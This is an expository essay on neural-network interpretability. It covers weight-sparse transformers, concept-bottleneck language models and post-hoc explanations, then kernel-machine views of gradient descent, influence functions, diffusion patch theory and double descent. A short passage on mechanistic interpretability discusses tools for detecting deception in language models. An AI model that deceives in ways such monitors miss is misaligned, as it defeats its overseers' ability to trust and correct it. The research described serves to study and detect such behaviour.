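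### When a label is wrong

Symbolic models can have the same problem. A lender's decision tree might have an internal variable called "stable employment", which a learning algorithm computes from forty columns of bank data. The tree would make the same decisions if the variable were called "number 17". Someone has to check whether it is high for people with steady jobs and low for everyone else, just as someone has to check whether a neuron responds to dogs. A model with a billion such variables would be very hard to follow even if every name were right. On this view, symbolic models look more transparent than networks partly because people have given their variables reassuring names.

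This is a good objection to assuming that any learned variable means what its label says. It is much weaker against Rudin's rule list, because "age" there comes from a date of birth on a court record and training cannot change what it means. But image and language networks start from pixels and fragments of words, so nearly everything one would want to name in them is learned. A readable version of such a network therefore has to label its variables correctly as well as get the arithmetic right.

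### Language models built to be read

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), tried to make the learned parts of a language model easier to identify. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, each neuron connects to thousands of others. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was left.

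They then gave the networks twenty simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text in Python, which requires the same kind of mark, single or double, at both ends. In the circuit for this task, one internal signal detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head, a component that moves information between words, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The network then produces the matching mark. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, so it is small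 enough to follow from start to finish.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how much of such a network people could understand one weight at a time. They removed a weight, recorded where in a text the network's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. They then tested the rule on new text by keeping the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this prevented at least 75% of the damage caused by removing the weight everywhere, and if keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply prevented at most 25%. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text.

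| Network | Non-zero weights with a rule that held up on new text |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

The two networks trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they share a design. Sparse training made the readable share of the weights about six times as large, but about nine in ten weights still had no reliable short description. A weight that makes no sense alone may still belong to a group that does, so these figures are not an upper limit on what people could understand.

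Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability. They do not expect sparse networks ever to match the best ordinary ones.

The small circuits also may not always be real. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the finding that sparse networks usually have smaller circuits, but then tried the search on a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the network had no reason to have learned the task.

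In another test, the network had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences in which one person was male and the other female. Many of the circuits it found failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, while the full network was right 81% of the time. Those circuits were apparently choosing the opposite of the second person's gender instead of matching the first person's. The replication attributes these failures to the search procedure and does not settle whether sparse training is a good idea.

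Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, took a less demanding route with Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They built a list of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion words and word fragments of training text. Just before the model's output, they added a layer that represents these concepts, along with a remainder for whatever the list misses. The score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. A user can therefore see which concepts raised a word's score, and can reduce a concept's influence without retraining the model.

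On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, adding the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. This is evidence against a steep trade-off between readability and ability, at least at this size.

But the exact sum covers only the last step. An ordinary network still determines how active each concept is, much as ordinary layers determine what counts as similar in a prototype network. If Steerling-8B gives "fraud" a high score, the user can see that this concept affected the next word, but needs another method to find out what in the text activated it and whether it really represents fraud.

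### Explanations as idealisations

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, agrees with Rudin that post-hoc explanations are partly false, but denies that this makes them useless. An explanation that captured everything in a complex network would be as hard to understand as the network, while a simpler one must get something wrong. Oh cites proofs that finding an explanation both short and exact is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models. Scientists often accept similar simplifications. A physicist calculating how long a stone takes to fall from a roof can ignore air resistance, knowing the error will be small, although the same calculation would be badly wrong for a feather.

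Oh calls the standard for such cases "bounded factivity", meaning that an explanation should be true within limits that its users state openly and test. Oh also argues, against Rudin, that a readable model is itself a simplification of the world. People accept such a model despite its errors, so they could accept a simplified account of a network on the same terms.

The comparison holds for a scientist who wants to learn about the world, because both methods give the scientist an approximation, but not for a defendant who wants to know why a court's model gave a high score. A readable model may be wrong about whether the defendant will reoffend, but the defendant can see exactly how it reached the score. With a post-hoc explanation, both the prediction and the account of how the model reached it may be wrong. Oh largely avoids this problem by limiting the defence to science.

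Oh's main example is a 2024 study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues. They used neural networks to detect signs of the disease in stained slices of human pancreas, and attribution methods to highlight what the networks relied on. Most research had focused on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied on two other cell types and on nerve tissue. The highlighted areas also suggested that clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. Klein and colleagues then measured the distances directly and found that the difference remained after they allowed for age, sex and body mass index.

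The explanations were clearly useful here, but the measurements made the finding credible, and they would have done so even if the heat maps had misrepresented the network. The maps may suggest good hypotheses more often than guesswork would, but one success cannot establish that. Oh accepts that a single case study is weak support.

Oh draws here on the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argues that the limit on our understanding is often "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent. If the evidence is good, scientists can learn from a model without knowing its inner workings. Klein and colleagues reduced link uncertainty by measuring tissue. This argument supports the use of opaque models in science as much as it supports explanations of them.

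It is harder to tell an idealisation from an explanation that simply deceives. Oh asks users to remain aware of where an explanation departs from the truth, but has not defined "bounded" in a way that can be measured. The COMPAS dispute suggests that an approximation needs a stated question as well as a stated range, and that someone must have measured its error on that question within that range. ProPublica's linear model could have been a fair summary of how scores varied across groups of defendants. It became misleading when people used it to decide whether the formula contained race, because the model could differ from the formula on exactly that point. Similarly, one can ignore air resistance when timing a stone's fall, but not when explaining how parachutes work.

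### A true slope without a rule

The idea of a limited range also answers part of Elton's argument. A network can have a perfectly good local explanation even if it follows no global rule. If $f$ is smooth near an input $x_0$, a straight line describes it well for small changes $h$:

$$f(x_0+h)=f(x_0)+f'(x_0)\,h+\text{error},\qquad |\text{error}|\le \tfrac{1}{2}Mh^2$$

Here $f'(x_0)$ is the slope at $x_0$, and $M$ is the fastest rate at which the slope changes nearby. If $M$ is 2, a step of 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.01, while a step of 1 allows an error of up to 1. With many input features, the gradient takes the place of the slope. The formula requires only that the function's slope changes slowly, whether the function came from an equation or from a table of examples.

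The local description is even more accurate for the model that joins stored squares. Between 2.0 and 2.1 the model is a straight line with a slope of 4.1, so raising the input by 0.01 raises the output by exactly 0.041, even though the model contains no rule for squaring. A short explanation of such a model's outputs can therefore be accurate, although Elton was right that the model need not have a short global rule behind it.

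The same line soon goes wrong, because the slope changes to 4.3 just past 2.1. At an input of 3, the line gives 8.1 and the model returns 9. At 10, the line gives 36.8 and the model returns 25, because it repeats its last stored value. So someone who learns that a slightly higher income would have raised their credit score a little cannot work out from that what doubling their income would do. The slope also doesn't show how the model computes its answers. This model takes weighted averages of stored values, but a model that computed the slope first would give the same answers.

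A local explanation that is true of the model can also mislead us about the world. Hasson and colleagues drew their parabola through noisy points, and noise affects slopes more than values. If someone had recorded the square of 2.1 as 4.31 instead of 4.41, the model's slope between 2.0 and 2.1 would be 3.1. An explanation that reported 3.1 would be faithful to the model but would describe a recording error rather than squares.

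Whether local explanations of real networks are useful therefore depends on how much an input can change before they become inaccurate. The tiny alterations that fool image classifiers suggest that, in some directions, even a very small change is too much. For an image with thousands of pixels, a linear approximation may be accurate for changes that nobody would notice and wrong for every change a person would care about, such as removing the dog.

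### Finding the mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability has a more ambitious goal. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical aim. They trace the field to the hypothesis that networks generalise through shared computation. On this view, a network can handle a new sentence because it reuses steps that worked on other sentences, whereas on the direct-fit account it can because the new sentence is close to sentences it was trained on. The two accounts can overlap, since a network might use shared steps to find and compare similar examples, but they lead people to expect different mechanisms inside the network.

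Researchers in this field usually begin by breaking the network into parts, such as neurons or patterns of activity across many neurons. They call a pattern that stands for something recognisable a "feature", and a group of connected features that performs a task a "circuit". They then guess what each part does and test the guess by intervening, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "Texas" and "California".

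Sharkey and colleagues do not assume that networks think as people do. They point to a small transformer that learned to add on a clock face using a method involving waves, which researchers understood only after the network had learned it. A network may therefore have a mechanism that a person would not have thought of.

Another circuit from Gao and colleagues shows this approach at its best. Their network had to decide whether a Python list needed one closing bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Because a long list dilutes the average, the researchers predicted that the full network would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. The researchers also fooled their network by putting stray opening brackets in a comment before the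 list.

With this explanation, they could predict failures they had not yet observed, which a heat map of one correct answer would not have allowed. The explanation is also relevant to Elton's list of brittle systems, such as the game player that failed when the paddle moved. The bracket network failed on unusual inputs because it had learned a crude rule and applied it consistently, so brittleness alone is weak evidence that a network has no rules.

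A claim about one circuit is wrong if the behaviour survives when researchers remove the circuit, if the behaviour disappears when they remove everything else, or if the circuit's predictions fail on new inputs. A claim that passes these tests may still be wrong. In a toy network with a known mechanism, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed that a popular tracing tool can match the network's behaviour while replacing a chain of steps with several one-step shortcuts.

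The general claim, that networks are made of parts people can understand, is much harder to refute. When a test fails, Sharkey and colleagues recommend either a better description of the parts or a better way of dividing the network. That is sensible, but it means no single failure counts against the whole programme, so the evidence would have to build up. The programme would look increasingly hopeless if researchers kept needing larger circuits as tasks became harder, until a circuit was about as complicated as the network, or if similar prompts kept leading to circuits with almost no parts in common. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

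The evidence so far is mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that individual neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as the patterns that researchers had trained special tools to find, and that researchers can trace causal circuits through these neurons. This is encouraging because neurons are part of the network and do not depend on a second model that might distort them. But identifying the parts does not show how they interact. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on this kind of research, notes that even perfectly chosen features would have to share a limited number of channels, so strong connections could appear between features that never affect each other on real text.

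In the meantime, some researchers are aiming for a partial account. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as so far "less immediately useful" than reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, though potentially more complete. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse network to imitate a large model on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. In an early trial, they trained a sparse network to match an ordinary one that was already trained. They then changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary network, which became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark.

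This standard is easier to meet than explaining everything a model does. A tool that reliably detected deception would be useful even if we didn't understand most of the model. But its success would show only that the model represents deception in a form the tool can detect, which could be true of a network that otherwise works by interpolating between examples.

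## Explaining a prediction by the training examples behind it

If a network interpolates, the natural explanation of an output is a list of the training examples it came from. For the earlier model that joins stored squares with straight lines, the list has at most two entries. For a deep network trained on millions of examples, researchers have to work out which ones mattered and how much, which they call data attribution.

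One can build a network whose predictions are easy to explain by training examples. *DeepNNK* (Shekkizhar and Ortega, 2020) keeps the layers that turn an image into a list of numbers but replaces the last layer, which normally picks the class. It finds the training examples with the most similar lists, then computes the non-negative weights with which those neighbours best reproduce the new image's list. A neighbour that adds nothing new gets a weight of zero, so only a few usually remain, and the prediction is the weighted average of their labels. Shekkizhar and Ortega report no loss of accuracy, and some gain where the original network had overfitted.

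Each prediction therefore comes with the training examples behind it. But the earlier layers still determine which examples count as similar, which was also the weak point of prototype networks. These examples also explain the modified network, not the ordinary one it replaced. Explaining an ordinary network this way requires tracing how each example shaped its weights.

### A formula for networks trained by gradient descent

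A kernel machine predicts by comparing the new input with every training example. It measures each similarity with a function called the kernel, multiplies it by a fixed weight for that example, and adds up the results. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that a network trained by gradient descent can be written in nearly this form.

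The similarity comes from training. Let $f(x,\theta)$ be the network's output for input $x$ when its weights are $\theta$. Two inputs are similar at a given moment if a small change in the weights that raises the output for one also raises it for the other. The path kernel adds up this similarity over the whole of training, from time 0 to $T$:

$$K(x,x_n)=\int_0^T K_t(x,x_n)\,dt,\qquad K_t(x,x_n)=\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_n,\theta_t)$$

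The proof is short. Each training step moves the weights to reduce the error on the training examples. By the chain rule, the effect of that step on the output for $x$ is a sum over those examples, in which each contributes its similarity to $x$ times its current error. Adding up all the steps gives

$$f(x,\theta_T)=f(x,\theta_0)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int_0^T e_n(t)\,K_t(x,x_n)\,dt$$

Here $e_n(t)$ is the derivative of the loss on example $n$. For squared error, this derivative is proportional to how far the output is above its target. To make the sum look like a kernel machine, Domingos rewrote it as $\sum_n a_n(x)K(x,x_n)$, where $a_n(x)$ is the average error on example $n$, weighted by that example's similarity to $x$ at each moment.

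But $a_n$ now depends on $x$, so each example has a different weight for every input, instead of the single weight a person can look up in an ordinary kernel machine. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call this dependence "difficult to interpret". They prefer to leave the errors inside the integral, where they no longer depend on $x$, but then the similarity changes at every step of training. Either way, someone who wants to know why a network gave an answer has to go through its whole training history.

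The mathematics has held up well. Domingos assumed infinitely small training steps. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends his result to steps of ordinary size and to the optimisers engineers use, such as Adam. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact version for classifiers.

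However, a network that fits this formula can still follow a rule. Suppose a model has one weight, $f(x)=wx$, and learns from examples in which $y=2x$. Its gradient with respect to $w$ is $x$, so the similarity between two inputs is their product. Inputs can therefore be similar without being close together, and 1 is more similar to 100 than to 2. As Domingos proved, the trained model is a weighted sum over its training examples, but it also doubles any number correctly, however far that number is from those examples.

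Courtois and colleagues read the theorem as a reason to expect that networks can only interpolate, but one of their networks learned a rule. It received a row of 128 positions with the edges of some shapes marked, and had to fill in the shapes. The correct method is to count the edges from the left and fill in wherever the count is odd. After training on rows with 10 edges, the network had an error of about $10^{-7}$ on rows with 20. A network with a slightly different design did not find the solution. A larger network filled in two-dimensional shapes almost perfectly but failed on shapes unlike its training data.

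### Removing one example

A narrower question is how an output would change if one training example had been missing. Influence functions estimate the answer from the trained model, because retraining without each example in turn would take far too long. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the idea from statistics to deep learning in 2017.

Let $L$ be the average loss over $n$ examples, and let $\theta^*$ be the weights that minimise it. Now add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to example $z$, whose own loss is $\ell(z)$. At the new minimum the total slope is zero again:

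$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla\ell(z,\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

Near $\theta^*$, the first term is approximately $H(\theta_\varepsilon-\theta^*)$. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes. Rearranging gives

$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta^*\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$$

Removing the example means setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$. The estimated change in a prediction is then the change in the weights multiplied by the gradient of the output.

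For example, fitting $y=wx$ by least squares to the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (5, 7) gives a slope of $\sum xy/\sum x^2=45/30=1.5$, so the model predicts 15 at $x=10$. Removing point $i$ would change the slope by an estimated $(wx_i-y_i)\,x_i/\sum x^2$. For the third point, that is $0.5\times5/30\approx0.083$, which would raise the prediction by 0.83.

| Point removed | Slope after refitting | True change in the prediction at 10 | Estimated change |
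|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.483 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| (2, 4) | 1.423 | −0.77 | −0.67 |
| (5, 7) | 2.000 | +5.00 | +0.83 |

The estimate identifies the right point but understates its effect by a factor of six. The formula assumes a small change, but removing the third point is a large one because that point contributes 25 of the 30 in $\sum x^2$. In a least-squares fit to thousands of points, one point rarely matters so much, so the estimates are usually close.

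### Checking the estimates by retraining

Influence estimates are less reliable for deep networks, because the derivation also assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, and a deep network's loss has many. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) began with networks small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly, trained on the Iris measurements of flowers. They used Spearman correlation to compare the estimates with the results of retraining. It is 1 if both rank the examples in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 for one trained without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it.

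On ImageNet, even retraining gave noisy results. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) thought the reason for the fragility of influence functions was still unclear, and in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* they re-examined the procedures researchers use to check the estimates. Checking them is difficult partly because training runs differ by chance, which can easily hide the effect of one example.

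Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoided this by fixing the network's starting weights and the order of the data, so they could study how one particular network would have turned out with different data. They worked backwards through every training step, rather than using the Hessian, to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each example's weight in the training loss would affect the final output.

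Ilyas and Engstrom tested their method with the linear datamodelling score. To compute it, they removed a random set of training examples, retrained the model and measured its loss on a test example. The attribution method predicted this loss by adding up the influences of the removed examples. They repeated this for many random sets, and the score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual losses. When they removed 1% of an image classifier's training data, their method scored 0.96, against about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

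So the influence of training data on a deep network can be calculated accurately, at least when only a little of the data is removed. The calculation is less accurate when 20% is removed, for the same reason that the estimate for (5, 7) was wrong. Explaining each output also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and engineers may have to adjust the training so that small changes in the data have proportionate effects. The Gemma test covered only fine-tuning, the last and much smaller stage of training, so it left out the earlier text, which accounts for most of what the model learned.

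Retraining a large language model thousands of times is impractical, so researchers also judge attribution methods by their usefulness, for instance in choosing good training data, as *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes. This is weaker evidence than retraining, because a method may find good data without finding what caused a given answer. *Under the Influence* (2026) raises the concern that a pretraining document may score highly for a chemistry question because it is also written as a list of questions, not because of its chemistry. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that redundant text and distractors in the training data make attribution less accurate. Methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith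 could pick whichever one supports their claim about whose data mattered.

### Pictures assembled from patches

A theory predicts individual outputs of some diffusion models directly from their training data. These models generate images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. A network that did this perfectly for a finite training set could only reproduce its training images, yet real networks produce new ones. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain this by two limits on convolutional networks, a common design for images. Such a network adjusts each pixel using only a small neighbourhood around it, and it treats all positions in the image alike.

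Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best a network could do under these limits. Each pixel's neighbourhood $p$ is compared with every patch $p_j$ of the same size in the training images, scaled to suit the current step. The pixel then moves towards a weighted average of the patches' central pixels, with weights

$$w_j\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p-p_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise left. As the noise disappears, the closest patch takes all the weight. This is local averaging, in which a prediction combines nearby training examples, but it works on patches and not whole pictures. Different parts of a new image can therefore come from different training images. If the training set is one black square and one white square, and neighbourhoods are three pixels wide, the theory allows any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel matches the majority of its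 neighbourhood.

They then gave the theory and the trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. Across two network designs and four sets of small images, including clothes and faces, the median $r^2$ ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. The theory used only one thing from the trained networks, the neighbourhood size at each step. It also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process each neighbourhood is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture develops into a leg without information about how many legs there are already.

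This is the best case for explanation by interpolation. The procedure is short enough to write down, and it predicts both successes and failures on individual images. It is less accurate for networks with attention, which can connect distant parts of a picture. For one such network, its median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory in which the network only reproduces training images. The comparison also covers only outputs. A trained network contains no library of patches to search, so it may produce similar pictures by different steps.

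Kamb and Ganguli credited the small neighbourhoods to the network's design, but *Beyond the Estimate* (2026) cites work by Lukoianov and colleagues suggesting that the statistics of the images can produce them. The particular patches may also matter less than the theory suggests. According to *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), separately trained diffusion models often turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures, even when they share no training images.

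### What a long list can tell someone

In the patch theory, each pixel of a finished picture has its own closest training patch, so a picture of 32 by 32 pixels may have 1,024 sources. A list of these sources would be correct in every entry but hardly easier to understand than the picture.

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) tested whether any single training source affects a generated picture. They built image generators by averaging the outputs of many smaller models, each trained on a different part of the data. To see what a generator would have produced without a given artist, they switched off every smaller model trained on that artist's work. For each generated picture, they removed every training image, person or artist in turn and recorded the largest change to the picture.

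Removing training images changed a generated image less and less as the training sets grew from 256 images to 162,770. The same trend held when researchers always removed the same proportion of the data, and when they retrained 1,282 ordinary models at a small scale. In one case, the training picture most like a generated landscape was an eighteenth-century view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones. Without any of Jones's paintings in its training data, the generator produced almost the same landscape.

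Dai argues in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that if removing each piece of data in turn doesn't change the output, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. That is reasonable for single pieces, but the data may still have influenced the output together, just as voters together decide an election won by a thousand votes even though no single vote changed the result. Dai and Gifford accept that larger groups may be responsible, and suspect that single examples stop mattering because many others contain the same information. *GUDA* estimates the effect of a whole group, such as a style or a kind of object, without retraining from scratch.

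A short list of training examples can be useful by itself. A developer who finds that one mislabelled scan caused a wrong diagnosis can correct the label. But suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that a thousand past borrowers each slightly lowered the applicant's score. The applicant learns almost nothing until someone describes what those borrowers had in common, perhaps a short credit history. That description is a new claim about the model, and it may be wrong. If most of the borrowers were also young, the model may have been responding to age. The lender could check by retraining the model without the older borrowers who had short histories and seeing whether the applicant's score rises.

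## What "interpolation" means and whether it excludes rules

Researchers use the word "interpolation" for three different things, and Elton's argument moves from one to another:

- Exact fit means that a model makes no errors on its training data. Statisticians call this the interpolation regime.
- Convex-hull interpolation means predicting for an input that is a weighted average of training inputs, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. If each input is a single number, the convex hull is the range from the smallest to the largest. If each input is a pair of numbers, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the training points.
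- Local averaging means predicting for a new input by combining the outputs of nearby training examples.

A model can do one of these without the others. A model that has learned the rule $y=2x$ from the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) fits both points exactly, but it can apply the rule to an input of 3, which lies outside the hull, and it doesn't average training outputs. A model that averages the outputs of the ten nearest examples is local but rarely fits its training data exactly, because it mixes each example's output with those of its neighbours.

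### From exact fit to local averaging

Large networks pass smoothly through their training points, and Elton takes this to imply "the inability to extrapolate". That does not follow, because $y=2x$ also passes smoothly through its training points and extrapolates perfectly. Elton also needs the premise that networks average locally, and supports it with a drawing of a parabola, where the computations are "clearly local", but this drawing cannot show how large networks work.

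Hasson and colleagues define interpolation as a local process that uses simple methods "like nearest neighbors or averaging". On that definition, an exact fit to the training data is not enough to show that a network interpolates.

Some models do behave exactly as Elton describes. Mitra (2021), in *Fitting Elephants*, explains one that predicts with a weighted average of the $k$ nearest training outputs:

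$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i},\qquad w_i=\log\frac{r_{k+1}}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest example. As $x$ approaches a training example, the distance between them shrinks to zero and the example's weight grows without limit, so the curve passes through every training point. Mitra fitted the model to 50 noisy points scattered around the line $y=x$. The fitted curve stayed close to the line except for narrow spikes at the training points, and it went flat beyond the range of the data. As the training set grows, the method's error approaches the lowest any method could achieve.

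A model can therefore fit its data exactly and predict well, yet be unable to extrapolate. Mitra suspects that deep networks succeed in a similar way, but mentions a rival account in which they generalise because training keeps their weights small. The averaging account also has trouble with inputs that vary in many ways. Mitra estimates that a local averager needs about a million examples to reach 90% accuracy if its inputs effectively vary in 10 dimensions, and the same formula gives $10^{51}$ for 100 dimensions. Local averaging of raw photographs is therefore impractical unless the photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could.

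### Double descent

Elton's other evidence is double descent. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, demonstrated it with 10,000 handwritten digits and a simple network. The network's first layer computed random features of each picture, and training adjusted only the weights on those features. As they added features, the following happened:

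1. With few features, the network was too simple. Adding more reduced the errors on both the training digits and new ones.
2. As the number of features approached 10,000, the network had almost enough freedom to fit every training digit. It began to use features that had little to do with the digits, and its errors on new digits rose.
3. At 10,000 features, it could just fit the training data exactly. This point is the interpolation threshold. The weights were very large, and the network could not classify new digits at all.
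4. Beyond the threshold, many different sets of weights fitted the data exactly, and the procedure chose the set with the smallest sum of squares. Each added feature made smaller weights possible. Errors on new digits fell again, eventually below their earlier minimum.

Small weights help because they usually produce a smoother function. When Belkin and colleagues fitted curves to ten points, a model with 4,000 features had much smaller weights and a smoother curve than one with 40. They also found double descent in a network whose layers were all trained, and in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

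### The same curve in linear regression

Ordinary linear regression can also produce double descent, and a small example shows why. Suppose the true output is the sum of two measurements. One training example has measurements (1, 1) and an output of 2. The other has measurements (1, 1.1), so its output should be 2.1, but someone recorded 2.4. A third measurement, unrelated to the true output, is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second. The new input is (1, 2, 0), so its true output is 3.

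| Measurements used | Fitted weights | Exact fit? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 2.2 | No | 2.2 |
| First two | −2, 4 | Yes | 6 |
| All three, smallest sum of squares | 0.99, 1.01, 0.30 | Yes | 3.01 |

With two weights and two examples, only one solution fits exactly. The second measurement barely differs between the examples, so fitting the recording error requires a weight of 4 on it. That weight throws the prediction far off when the second measurement is 2. Adding the third measurement improves the prediction, even though the measurement itself is useless, because its weight can help fit the error and the other weights return almost to their true values.

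ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* gives the general formula. Up to the threshold, the gap between the model's prediction for a new input $x$ and the best linear prediction is

$$\sum_r \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\,(x\cdot v_r)\,(u_r\cdot E)$$

The sum runs over the independent directions in which the training inputs vary. For each direction, $\sigma_r$ measures how much they vary, $x\cdot v_r$ measures how far the new input lies along it, and $u_r\cdot E$ measures how much of the unexplained error in the training outputs lines up with it. The prediction is very bad only when $\sigma_r$ is small and both $x\cdot v_r$ and $u_r\cdot E$ are large. In experiments on three real datasets and one artificial one, removing any of these conditions reduced or eliminated the peak. Very small values of $\sigma_r$ are most likely near the threshold, because each new example tends to resemble a mixture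 of earlier ones and adds little variation in a new direction.

The second descent does not always happen. On one of the real datasets, which covered life expectancy, test error stayed high even when the model had more parameters than examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also cautions that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better.

In the small example, the three-measurement model fits its data exactly and predicts well, but it cannot be averaging nearby outputs, because its prediction of 3.01 is higher than both training outputs, 2 and 2.4. The model has come close to learning the rule "add the first two measurements". Double descent alone is therefore not evidence of local averaging.

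Double descent may not have much to do with exact fit. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined the experiments on methods other than deep networks. In the random-forest experiment, Belkin and colleagues first grew a single tree until it fitted the data, then added more trees. The error began to fall a second time exactly when they switched from growing the tree to adding trees. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak in error by switching earlier. They argue that something similar happens in linear regression, where features added after the model can fit the data exactly give it better directions but no more freedom to fit the data.

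Their results do not cover deep networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that mathematicians have described double descent rigorously for linear regression and a few related models, but that there is still no complete theory of it.

### What chooses between exact fits

If many functions fit the training data exactly, the function a learner arrives at depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some functions over others. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that this idea explains double descent and much else that people find puzzling about large networks. He also notes that physicists described double descent as early as 1989.

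Consider fitting the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) with the curve $ax+bx^2+cx^3$. The two points require

$$a+b+c=2,\qquad 2a+4b+8c=4$$

With three unknowns and two equations, we can choose $c$ freely. For any $c$, the curve with $a=2+2c$ and $b=-3c$ passes through both points. Its prediction at 3 is $6+6c$, so an exact fit can predict any number there. The solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients is $(10/7,\,6/7,\,-2/7)$, and the rule $y=2x$ is the solution $(2,0,0)$. The table compares these two solutions with a local averager that joins the two points with a straight line and repeats the nearest value outside them.

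| Model | Prediction at 1.5 | At 3 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local averaging | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Cubic with the smallest sum of squares | 3.11 | 4.29 | −185.71 |
| $y=2x$ | 3.00 | 6.00 | 20.00 |

All three fit the data exactly and nearly agree between the training points, but they differ widely at 10. A small change in the bias is enough to select the rule $(2,0,0)$, because the learner reaches it by minimising the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients instead of the sum of their squares.

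Wilson's own example is a penalty that increases with the power of $x$. If the penalty on a squared coefficient is ten times as heavy for each successive power, the prediction at 3 is 5.88, already close to the rule. In his experiments, a polynomial with powers up to 150 and such a penalty produced simple curves when the data had a simple pattern, and could also fit pure noise perfectly. Like the network that memorised random labels, this polynomial can store its examples, but when they follow a pattern it does more than store them.

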